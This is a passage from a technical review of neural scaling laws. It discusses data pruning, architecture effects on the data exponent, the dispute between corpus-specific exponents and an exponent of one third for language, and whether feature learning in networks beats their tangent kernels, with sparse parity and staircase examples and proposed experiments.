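Keeping a fixed fraction r of the pool is not enough to change the exponent, even if pruning loses nothing. In that case, n kept examples are as good as the n/r they came from, so the error is C × (n/r)^(-α). With r = 0.3 and α = 0.35, this is 34 per cent lower than the error from n unpruned examples, whatever n is. The exponent increases only if the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows. If N^b examples from a pool of N contain all the useful information, the exponent becomes α/b, so b = 0.5 would double it.

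Pruning the training data can lower the error, but two studies from 2023 do not establish a lasting increase in the exponent. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep those with the best scores cannot beat the power law when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less, and that most of them do worse than random selection. *Cluster-based pruning techniques for audio data* (2023) reports that simple pruning beat random selection, while an established scoring method did no better than random. Some of its curves stopped following a single power law as n grew.

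### Architecture and optimiser

Bahri and colleagues found that varying the depth of Wide ResNets from 10 to 40 layers had only a mild effect on the exponent on CIFAR-10. Widening the networks up to twelvefold raised the exponent until it levelled off at a certain width. This is probably because narrow networks run out of capacity, which flattens their learning curves.

On TinyStories, GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers both had slopes compatible with the predicted 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues also used Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, to estimate how uncertainty falls with context, and found the same decay. They suggest that many deep architectures may share an exponent on a given dataset and differ only in the constant.

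Changes in training have had similarly small effects on the data exponent. In a comparison cited by Liu and Gore, the optimiser Muon sped up training by a constant factor relative to the more common Adam, but the exponent was similar. When Barkeshli and colleagues changed how the initial weights and learning rates depend on a network's width, the model-size exponent on FineWeb-edu rose from about 0.35 to 0.5, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. The two setups also differed in context length and batch size.

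The data exponent seems fairly stable among deep networks that already suit the task, but larger changes affect it. In the theory of local kernels, for example, the exponent depends on the filter size.

### Corpus-specific exponents or one third

Researchers disagree most sharply about the exponent for language. Cagnetta and colleagues predict a different exponent for each text dataset, 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, while Liu and Gore predict one third for all current language models. Both groups report good agreement with trained networks, but their measurements differ in two important ways.

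| | Cagnetta and colleagues | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted quantity | Total loss | Loss above a fitted floor |
| What grows along the curve | Distinct tokens | Tokens and training steps together |
| Passes over the text | 8 to 64, tuned for each n | About one |
| Text | TinyStories, WikiText | Training text of Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer |
| Exponent in free fits | 0.15 to 0.19 and 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.31 to 0.37 |

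Irreducible loss alone could explain the gap, because it makes the total loss fall less steeply than the excess loss. If the true exponent were one third, the slopes of 0.185 on TinyStories and 0.141 on WikiText would mean that 44 and 58 per cent of the loss, respectively, was irreducible in the measured range, and neither share is implausible.

Such a floor would also make the curve flatten as n grows. If the floor made up 44 per cent of the loss in the middle of a hundredfold range of n, the slope would fall from 0.24 at the smallest n to 0.12 at the largest. The TinyStories curve does flatten at larger n, but the network's limited context could also explain that.

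Even the difference between the two corpora is uncertain, because their predicted exponents differ by 0.044, only about one and a half standard errors. The measured slopes differ more clearly, but two corpora with different loss floors would have different slopes of the total loss even if their excess losses fell with the same exponent.

The evidence for an exponent of one third also depends on the fit. Published data exponents for the Farseer runs range from 0.16 to 0.35, depending on the formula and which runs the fit leaves out. The lowest value is in the range that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for their two corpora.

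Liu and Gore suggest that text statistics set the exponent early in training and the softmax sets it later. If both laws describe excess loss on the same text, they cannot both hold indefinitely. The data-limited law, n^(-0.185), describes the lowest loss that an architecture can reach with n distinct tokens and any number of passes. A single pass is one of the options, so it cannot reach a lower loss. But a single-pass loss that falls as n^(-1/3) would eventually drop below one that falls as n^(-0.185), whatever the constants are. For the suggestion to work, either the data-limited curve must become steeper at larger n, or 0.185 must be the slope of the total loss rather than the exponent of the excess loss.

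### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would use one architecture on several corpora and vary distinct tokens and training time separately:

1. Choose corpora with clearly different predicted exponents γ/(2β), measured before any learning curve. At least one prediction should be above one third and one well below it.
2. Use the same tokeniser, network and maximum context for all of them, with a network large enough that model size does not limit the loss.
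3. For each corpus, take nested subsets of n distinct tokens over at least a thousandfold range. Train on each subset until further passes no longer lower the test loss, and record the loss throughout.
4. Estimate one floor per corpus from all of its curves together, and use the same procedure for every corpus.

When the training set grows a thousandfold, the excess loss falls 3.6-fold if the exponent is 0.185 and tenfold if it is one third. A wrong estimate of the loss floor could blur that difference, so some of the corpora should be artificial. If text comes from a known random source, the floor can be calculated instead of fitted. Cagnetta and colleagues also point to artificial languages in which γ and β can vary independently. The experiment would need a moderate amount of compute, since their largest GPT-2-style runs took about two days on a single processor.

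If the lowest excess losses on the corpora fall with the exponents γ/(2β), the statistics of the text set the data exponent. If they all fall with an exponent of one third, the corpus-specific values came from the floor. The recorded losses would also show whether, for a fixed set of tokens, the loss approaches its final value as training time to the power -1/3. If it does, the exponent of one third would describe how networks approach the limit set by their data, and the exponent of that limit could still differ between corpora.

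## Whether networks must learn features, and whether training can find them

Some proposed explanations require training to change a network's internal features. If those changes affect the data exponent, the network's learning curve should fall more steeply than that of the same network with frozen features. If they affect only the constant, the two curves should be parallel on logarithmic axes. Researchers also dispute whether gradient descent can find the structure in a task, since a target can have a short description and still give gradient descent no useful signal.

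### Networks against their own kernels

Every network has a natural fixed-feature counterpart. Let f(w, x) be the output on input x with parameters w, and let w₀ be the initial parameters. For small changes in the parameters,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w - w₀),

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each parameter. If this holds throughout training, the network only reweights the fixed features ∇f(w₀, x). Training then amounts to kernel regression with the kernel ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x'), known as the neural tangent kernel. With one common way of scaling the initial weights, the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity.

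*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compared a convolutional network with its own tangent kernel and with the kernel of an infinitely wide version. All three were trained with the same optimiser settings to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m.

| Learner | Exponent of the classification error | Growth in data that halves the error |
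|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels in the first layer | 0.307 | 10 |
| Same, three times the learning rate | 0.333 | 8 |
| Same, a tenth of the learning rate | 0.262 | 14 |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | 12 |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 12 |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 |
| Kernel of the 64-channel network | 0.185 | 42 |

The network had a larger exponent than either kernel in every variant, including runs without early stopping or momentum, so feature learning changes the exponent on this task and not just the constant. But the task is learnable without feature learning, since both kernels' exponents are already about 300 times 0.00065, the classical value for a Lipschitz target on images of this size.

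The result rules out one simple account, in which the spectrum of the initial tangent kernel sets the trained network's exponent. It does not rule out every fixed kernel, because Vyas and colleagues compared the network only with its own kernels and note that a better one may exist. It also shows that the intrinsic dimension of the images alone cannot determine the exponent, because all three learners trained on the same images.

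They then asked how much data the network needs to learn its features. They trained the network on m images, computed the tangent kernel at the final parameters and used it for kernel regression. When they used the same images for training and regression, this kernel did about as well as the network, so the change in the kernel during training accounts for the network's advantage. The kernel kept improving as m grew from 500 to about a million, with no sign that the network had reached a final set of features.

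Kernels taken after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. These values are probably low because each kernel already contains information from thousands of labelled images, so its error is low even when n is small, and further examples add less. The 64,000-image kernel had the smaller exponent but performed better.

Evidence from CIFAR-10 is less favourable to feature learning. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that the learning curves of a wide ResNet and its tangent kernel fell at a similar rate up to about 10,000 images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a later separation between the curves would be hard to see. The ResNet's width may also matter, because Vyas and colleagues found that, at a fixed sample size, their networks eventually got worse as they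 grew wider, approaching the error of the infinitely wide kernel.

How much a network's features change during training is a poor guide to how much they help. Göring and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with either true or shuffled labels, and its tangent kernel changed by similar amounts in both cases. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that, under a suitable definition, features also evolve in the infinitely wide kernel regime. Comparing learning curves avoids this dispute about definitions.

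### Images on which kernels win

For fully connected networks, feature learning can make image classification worse. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, trained very wide networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On all three, the kernel version, whose features stay fixed, had lower test error than the version that learned features.

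They explain this by the number of distinct units the trained network uses. With feature learning, the units cluster until the network behaves as if it had at most about n of them. Each ReLU unit leaves a kink in the prediction where it switches on. A kernel's prediction is smoother because it is spread over a continuous range of units.

For random targets with s derivatives on a sphere of dimension D, Petrini and colleagues derived these exponents for the squared error:

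- tangent kernel: min(2D + 2, 2s)/D
- feature learning: min(D + 3, 2s)/D

For a constant target on a four-dimensional sphere, the exponents are 2.5 for the kernel and 1.75 for feature learning, and simulations matched these values. For less smooth targets, both exponents equal the classical noiseless rate of 2s/D, where s is the number of derivatives the target has and D is the dimension of the sphere. Small colour images, once normalised, lie on a sphere of 3,071 dimensions, where the two exponents differ only for targets with more than 1,537 derivatives. Feature learning therefore does not overcome the curse of dimensionality for a generic smooth target, and these formulas cannot by themselves explain the results on images.

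In a separate measurement on images, Petrini and colleagues found that, relative to random noise of the same size, small deformations changed the kernel's predictions less than the network's on all three datasets. This could explain the kernel's advantage, but the measurement does not prove that it does.

In modern convolutional networks, by contrast, sensitivity to deformations falls as the network learns features. Petrini and colleagues conclude that no one has yet sufficiently explained why feature learning succeeds in these architectures. Most of the theory that predicts a benefit from feature learning concerns fully connected networks, which perform better on these images without it.

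### When learned features raise the exponent

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out when learned features should help. Their network can strengthen or weaken combinations of its initial features during training, but it cannot leave the space they span. As in the kernel formula, suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(-b) and the target's power in feature i as i^(-a). The argument has three steps:

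1. With fixed features, gradient descent learns feature i at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. After training time τ it has learned about τ^(1/b) features, and the loss falls as τ^(-r) with r = (a - 1)/b.
2. With adaptable features, suppose the loss falls as τ^(-χ). For r below 1, the kernel keeps growing during training, in proportion to τ^(1-χ). This has the same effect as training the fixed kernel for a time τ^(2-χ), so the loss falls as τ^(-r(2-χ)).
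3. The two expressions for the loss must agree, so χ = r(2 - χ), which gives χ = 2r/(1 + r).

For small r, the exponent nearly doubles. When r is above 1, the target lies in the initial kernel's function space. The kernel then soon stops growing, the exponent stays at r, and feature learning lowers only the constant.

Image tasks are among those where feature learning helps. On a million synthetic digits, r is 0.3 and the predicted exponent with feature learning is 0.46. On CIFAR-5m, r is about 0.075 and the predicted exponent is 0.14, so halving the loss should take about 140 times as much training time, compared with about 10,000 times without feature learning. The digit network followed the prediction. The CIFAR-5m network followed it at first and then improved faster, perhaps because its features left the span of the initial ones.

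Bordelon and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer on web text. With strong feature learning, its loss initially fell with an exponent roughly twice that of the nearly frozen version. This is some of the most direct evidence that features affect the exponent in language, but it comes from one small model, and the fit did not include a loss floor.

These exponents describe training time in a single pass, which is a weaker result than a gain in sample complexity. With one pass and a fixed batch size, n is proportional to τ, so a fixed kernel learns only about n^(1/b) features from n examples. Kernel regression that fits all n examples learns about n features, and its exponent is a - 1. For CIFAR-5m this is 0.15, slightly above the 0.14 predicted for a network that learns features in one pass. The theory explains faster training but does not show that the network needs fewer distinct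 examples than a fully trained kernel. The comparison by Vyas and colleagues tests that question more directly, because their learners could train on each example many times.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, isolated the role of the data by taking a single gradient step and then running kernel regression on the updated features. The step strengthens the kernel along one pattern aligned with the training outputs, which multiplies every prediction by a constant of at least 1. This partly undoes the shrinkage from the ridge penalty, but it also amplifies noise.

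No step size beats ridge regression with the best penalty on the original features if the inputs vary equally in every direction, or if they vary more in one direction but the target does not depend on it. A gain is possible when the extra variance is large and the target depends strongly enough on that direction. This calculation covers only linear targets and one step, but, as in the results on images, learned features help when the data have a structure that the network can pick up.

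### A kernel with the right layout

Targets with many levels of structure are the hardest test for fixed features. *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart, 2022) studies deep convolutional networks in the limit of infinite width, where they become kernels. The network is laid out as a tree, so with filter sizes of 3, 2 and 2, units in successive layers receive information from 3, 6 and 12 neighbouring inputs.

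The kernel's features have the same structure, with each layer contributing features that depend only on the inputs in its units' receptive fields. Slowly varying features of small patches have the largest eigenvalues, so the kernel learns them from the fewest examples. If the target depends on only 3 neighbouring inputs, the exponent is determined by those 3 rather than by the 12 inputs the whole network covers. Shallow local kernels cannot adapt to the target in this way.

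When the target depends on the whole input, the exponent falls to order 1/d, and the number of examples needed for a given error grows exponentially with d. Cagnetta and colleagues found this even when the target was a deep convolutional network with random weights and the same layout as the learner, so a hierarchical layout alone does not make a task learnable.

Feature learning could not have prevented this failure. An infinitely wide network with random weights is a random function with a Gaussian distribution. For such targets, kernel regression with the matching kernel has the lowest average squared error of any method, even though its features are fixed. These targets are hard because they contain too much independent detail, like the bumps in the classical lower bound. The Random Hierarchy Model also has a tree structure and depends on every input, but a small set of rules determines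 its labels, and trained deep networks can learn those rules.

In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025) estimate how many examples an ideal learner needs. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights closely matches the target. They show that the number of examples must be at least proportional to ln(1/P), much as in the bounds based on description length. To estimate P, they compare ways a random network could match the target, such as one layer amplifying a useful feature or a few units specialising in it. The most probable way indicates what kind of feature learning to expect.

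This approach reproduces several known results on how the required sample size grows with dimension and width. But Rubin and colleagues assume that training has run long enough to sample from all networks that fit the data, each weighted by its initial probability. The bound gives the amount of information the learner needs, without showing that gradient descent can reach such a network in a realistic time.

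### Sparse parity

The gap between information and training is clearest for sparse parity. The input is a list of d random signs, each +1 or -1, and the target is the product of p of them, at positions the learner does not know. For d = 1,000 and p = 10, there are 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of positions.

Very few examples are enough to identify the right set. A wrong set gives the correct answer on each example with probability one half, so after 85 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is below one per cent. Trying all the sets would take far too long. Without noise, however, we can write each sign as a 0 or a 1, which turns the product into a sum modulo 2, and find the ten positions by solving a system of linear equations built from slightly more than 1,000 examples.

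Gradient descent has no such shortcut, because a partial solution gives no signal. A learner that has found nine of the ten positions still predicts no better than chance. The product of any smaller group of signs, or of any other group of ten, has zero correlation with the target.

In the statistical query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and output, with values between -1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance t. The learner never sees individual examples. Each component of a gradient is an average of this kind. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe the model as covering most practical algorithms.

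For parity, a query is informative only if its function correlates with the target. The squared correlations of any one function with all possible parities add up to at most 1, so the function can have a correlation above t with at most 1/t² parities. If each step uses a million new examples, sampling noise hides correlations below about 0.001, so a query can test at most about a million parities. Covering all 2.6 × 10^23 then takes at least 2.6 × 10^17 queries. A network with a billion parameters makes a billion queries per step, so it would need at least 260 million steps, even if no two queries tested the same parity.

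This bound allows any error within the tolerance, but real gradients are somewhat more informative than that. Training repeatedly on the same examples can also extract information that such averages hide, so the bound does not apply to every training run. For small p, learning parity takes a lot of computation but is possible, since there are only 166 million parities of three signs out of 1,000. Still, the example shows that a task's short description cannot by itself explain why a deep network learns it.

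### Staircases

Adding simpler terms to a parity can make it easy to learn. Consider the target

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The sign x₁ correlates with the output on its own, so gradient descent soon finds it. Once a unit responds to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a clear gradient on the weight for x₂, and finding x₂ then produces one for x₃ in the same way. Each stage searches only d positions instead of all combinations of three.

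Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues named this the staircase property. A function has the more general merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new position to those already present. They showed that this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn a function of a few signs by stochastic gradient descent from a number of examples proportional to d.

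Kernel regression with a kernel that treats all positions alike cannot use the staircase, because learning x₁ and x₁x₂ does not change its features. For d = 1,000, it still needs on the order of 166 million examples to separate x₁x₂x₃ from the other three-way products.

In the experiments of Göring and colleagues on merged-staircase targets, networks and their tangent kernels performed similarly up to about 1,000 examples. With more examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower, and a four-layer network trained on 20,000 examples reached a test loss of 2 × 10^-7. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, networks and kernels had similar learning curves. Either the CIFAR-10 labels depend less on features that only training can find, or the networks need more than 10,000 images to find them.

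### Manifolds that are hard to learn on

Low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee that training succeeds either. Kiani and colleagues proved that learning a target network with one hidden layer can be exponentially hard even when the inputs lie on a smooth, low-dimensional manifold with no sharp bends.

Their construction uses a curve, so the intrinsic dimension k is 1. The curve passes through exponentially many corner regions of the d-dimensional cube. Each corner is a list of d binary values, so a target on the curve can reproduce a hard function of binary inputs, such as a parity. The hardness result holds for statistical-query algorithms and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for efficient algorithms in general.

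Their measure of smoothness is the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A small reach allows sharp bends or lets distant parts of the manifold pass close to each other. The hard examples exist when the reach grows more slowly than √d. When it grows faster, the manifold has too little room to fold, and learning is feasible.

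With n examples on a curve of length ℓ, neighbours lie about ℓ/n apart, so the gaps shrink with n at the same rate as on a straight line. But if the curve visits exponentially many corners, ℓ is exponential in d, and the gaps become small only when n exceeds ℓ. The dimension d therefore affects the constant factor ℓ rather than the exponent of n.

Kiani and colleagues also show that networks of fixed depth are learnable if a number of examples polynomial in d is enough to place one near almost every point of the manifold, because a learner can then predict from nearby examples. The manifold explanation therefore requires limited volume as well as a small k. Images of a printed letter that vary only in position, size and angle plausibly meet both conditions, since four numbers with limited ranges describe them. It is uncertain whether photographs in general do. Kiani and colleagues suspect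 that real data fall between their easy and hard cases, with an intrinsic dimension that varies from place to place.

### Clues in hierarchical data

In hierarchical data, correlations can provide the missing signal. In the Random Hierarchy Model, pairs of neighbouring symbols carry some information about the class on their own, so a network can learn the rules from the lowest level up. The parity version has the same tree but lacks these correlations.

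Additional relevant inputs also increase the difficulty of the two tasks by very different amounts. With eight synonyms per symbol, doubling the input length multiplies the number of examples required by eight. For sparse parity with d = 1,000, going from 10 relevant signs to 20 raises the number of possible parities from 2.6 × 10^23 to 3.4 × 10^41.

Text also contains partial clues, since nearby tokens are strongly correlated and distant ones more weakly. The usable-context theory assumes that a network learns to use tokens at a given distance soon after their correlations become detectable. That assumption could fail if, as in parity, several earlier tokens determined the next one only jointly, because they could then be highly informative without any pairwise correlation. A model's success on ordinary text therefore suggests that much of the text's structure comes with simpler clues, although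 the theory does not explain why.

These results show that a task can have a short description, a low intrinsic dimension or a compositional target and still not be learnable by gradient descent in practice. Explaining learnability also requires identifying what early training can detect, such as a linear trend, a common pair of tokens or a local patch that occurs more often in one class. The learning-curve exponent depends both on whether such signals exist and on how quickly they weaken as the remaining structure gets more complex.

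### Tests for large models

Computing the full tangent kernel of a large language model is impractical, but Nikolaou and colleagues found a way to estimate which of its eigenvalues drive learning with less computation. Their measure divides the squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the parameters by the product of the squared size of the outputs' gradients and the squared size of the loss's gradient with respect to the outputs. The result is near 1 when the largest eigenvalues drive learning and near 0 when small ones do. Tracking it less than doubles the computation needed for training.

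In the language models studied, the outputs' gradients grew during training, which offset about a factor of ten of the slowdown from learning weaker features. The gradients stayed constant when the features were frozen. This difference helps explain how feature learning sustains progress.

To find out whether learning features changes the data exponent in language, researchers could train a model and its linearised version on the same nested subsets of text. Gradient descent can train the linearised model directly, without computing the kernel. The linearisation should start from random parameters, since a pretrained kernel benefits from earlier training, which distorts the slope. Both versions should train until further passes stop helping, and both fits should use the same irreducible loss. That loss would have to be estimated precisely, because if the exponents differed by as much as on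 the dog-and-horse task, the ratio of the two excess losses would only about double over a thousandfold range of n.

A separate experiment could test the role of partial clues by hiding two artificial tasks in the training text, equally common and with descriptions of equal length. The answer to one would be the parity of three marked words among many, and the answer to the other would follow a staircase built from three such words. If frequency alone determines when a model learns a skill, as the quantization model assumes, both tasks should become learnable at about the same n. If gradient descent depends on partial clues, the staircase should become learnable at a much smaller n, and the gap should widen as the number of candidate words grows.
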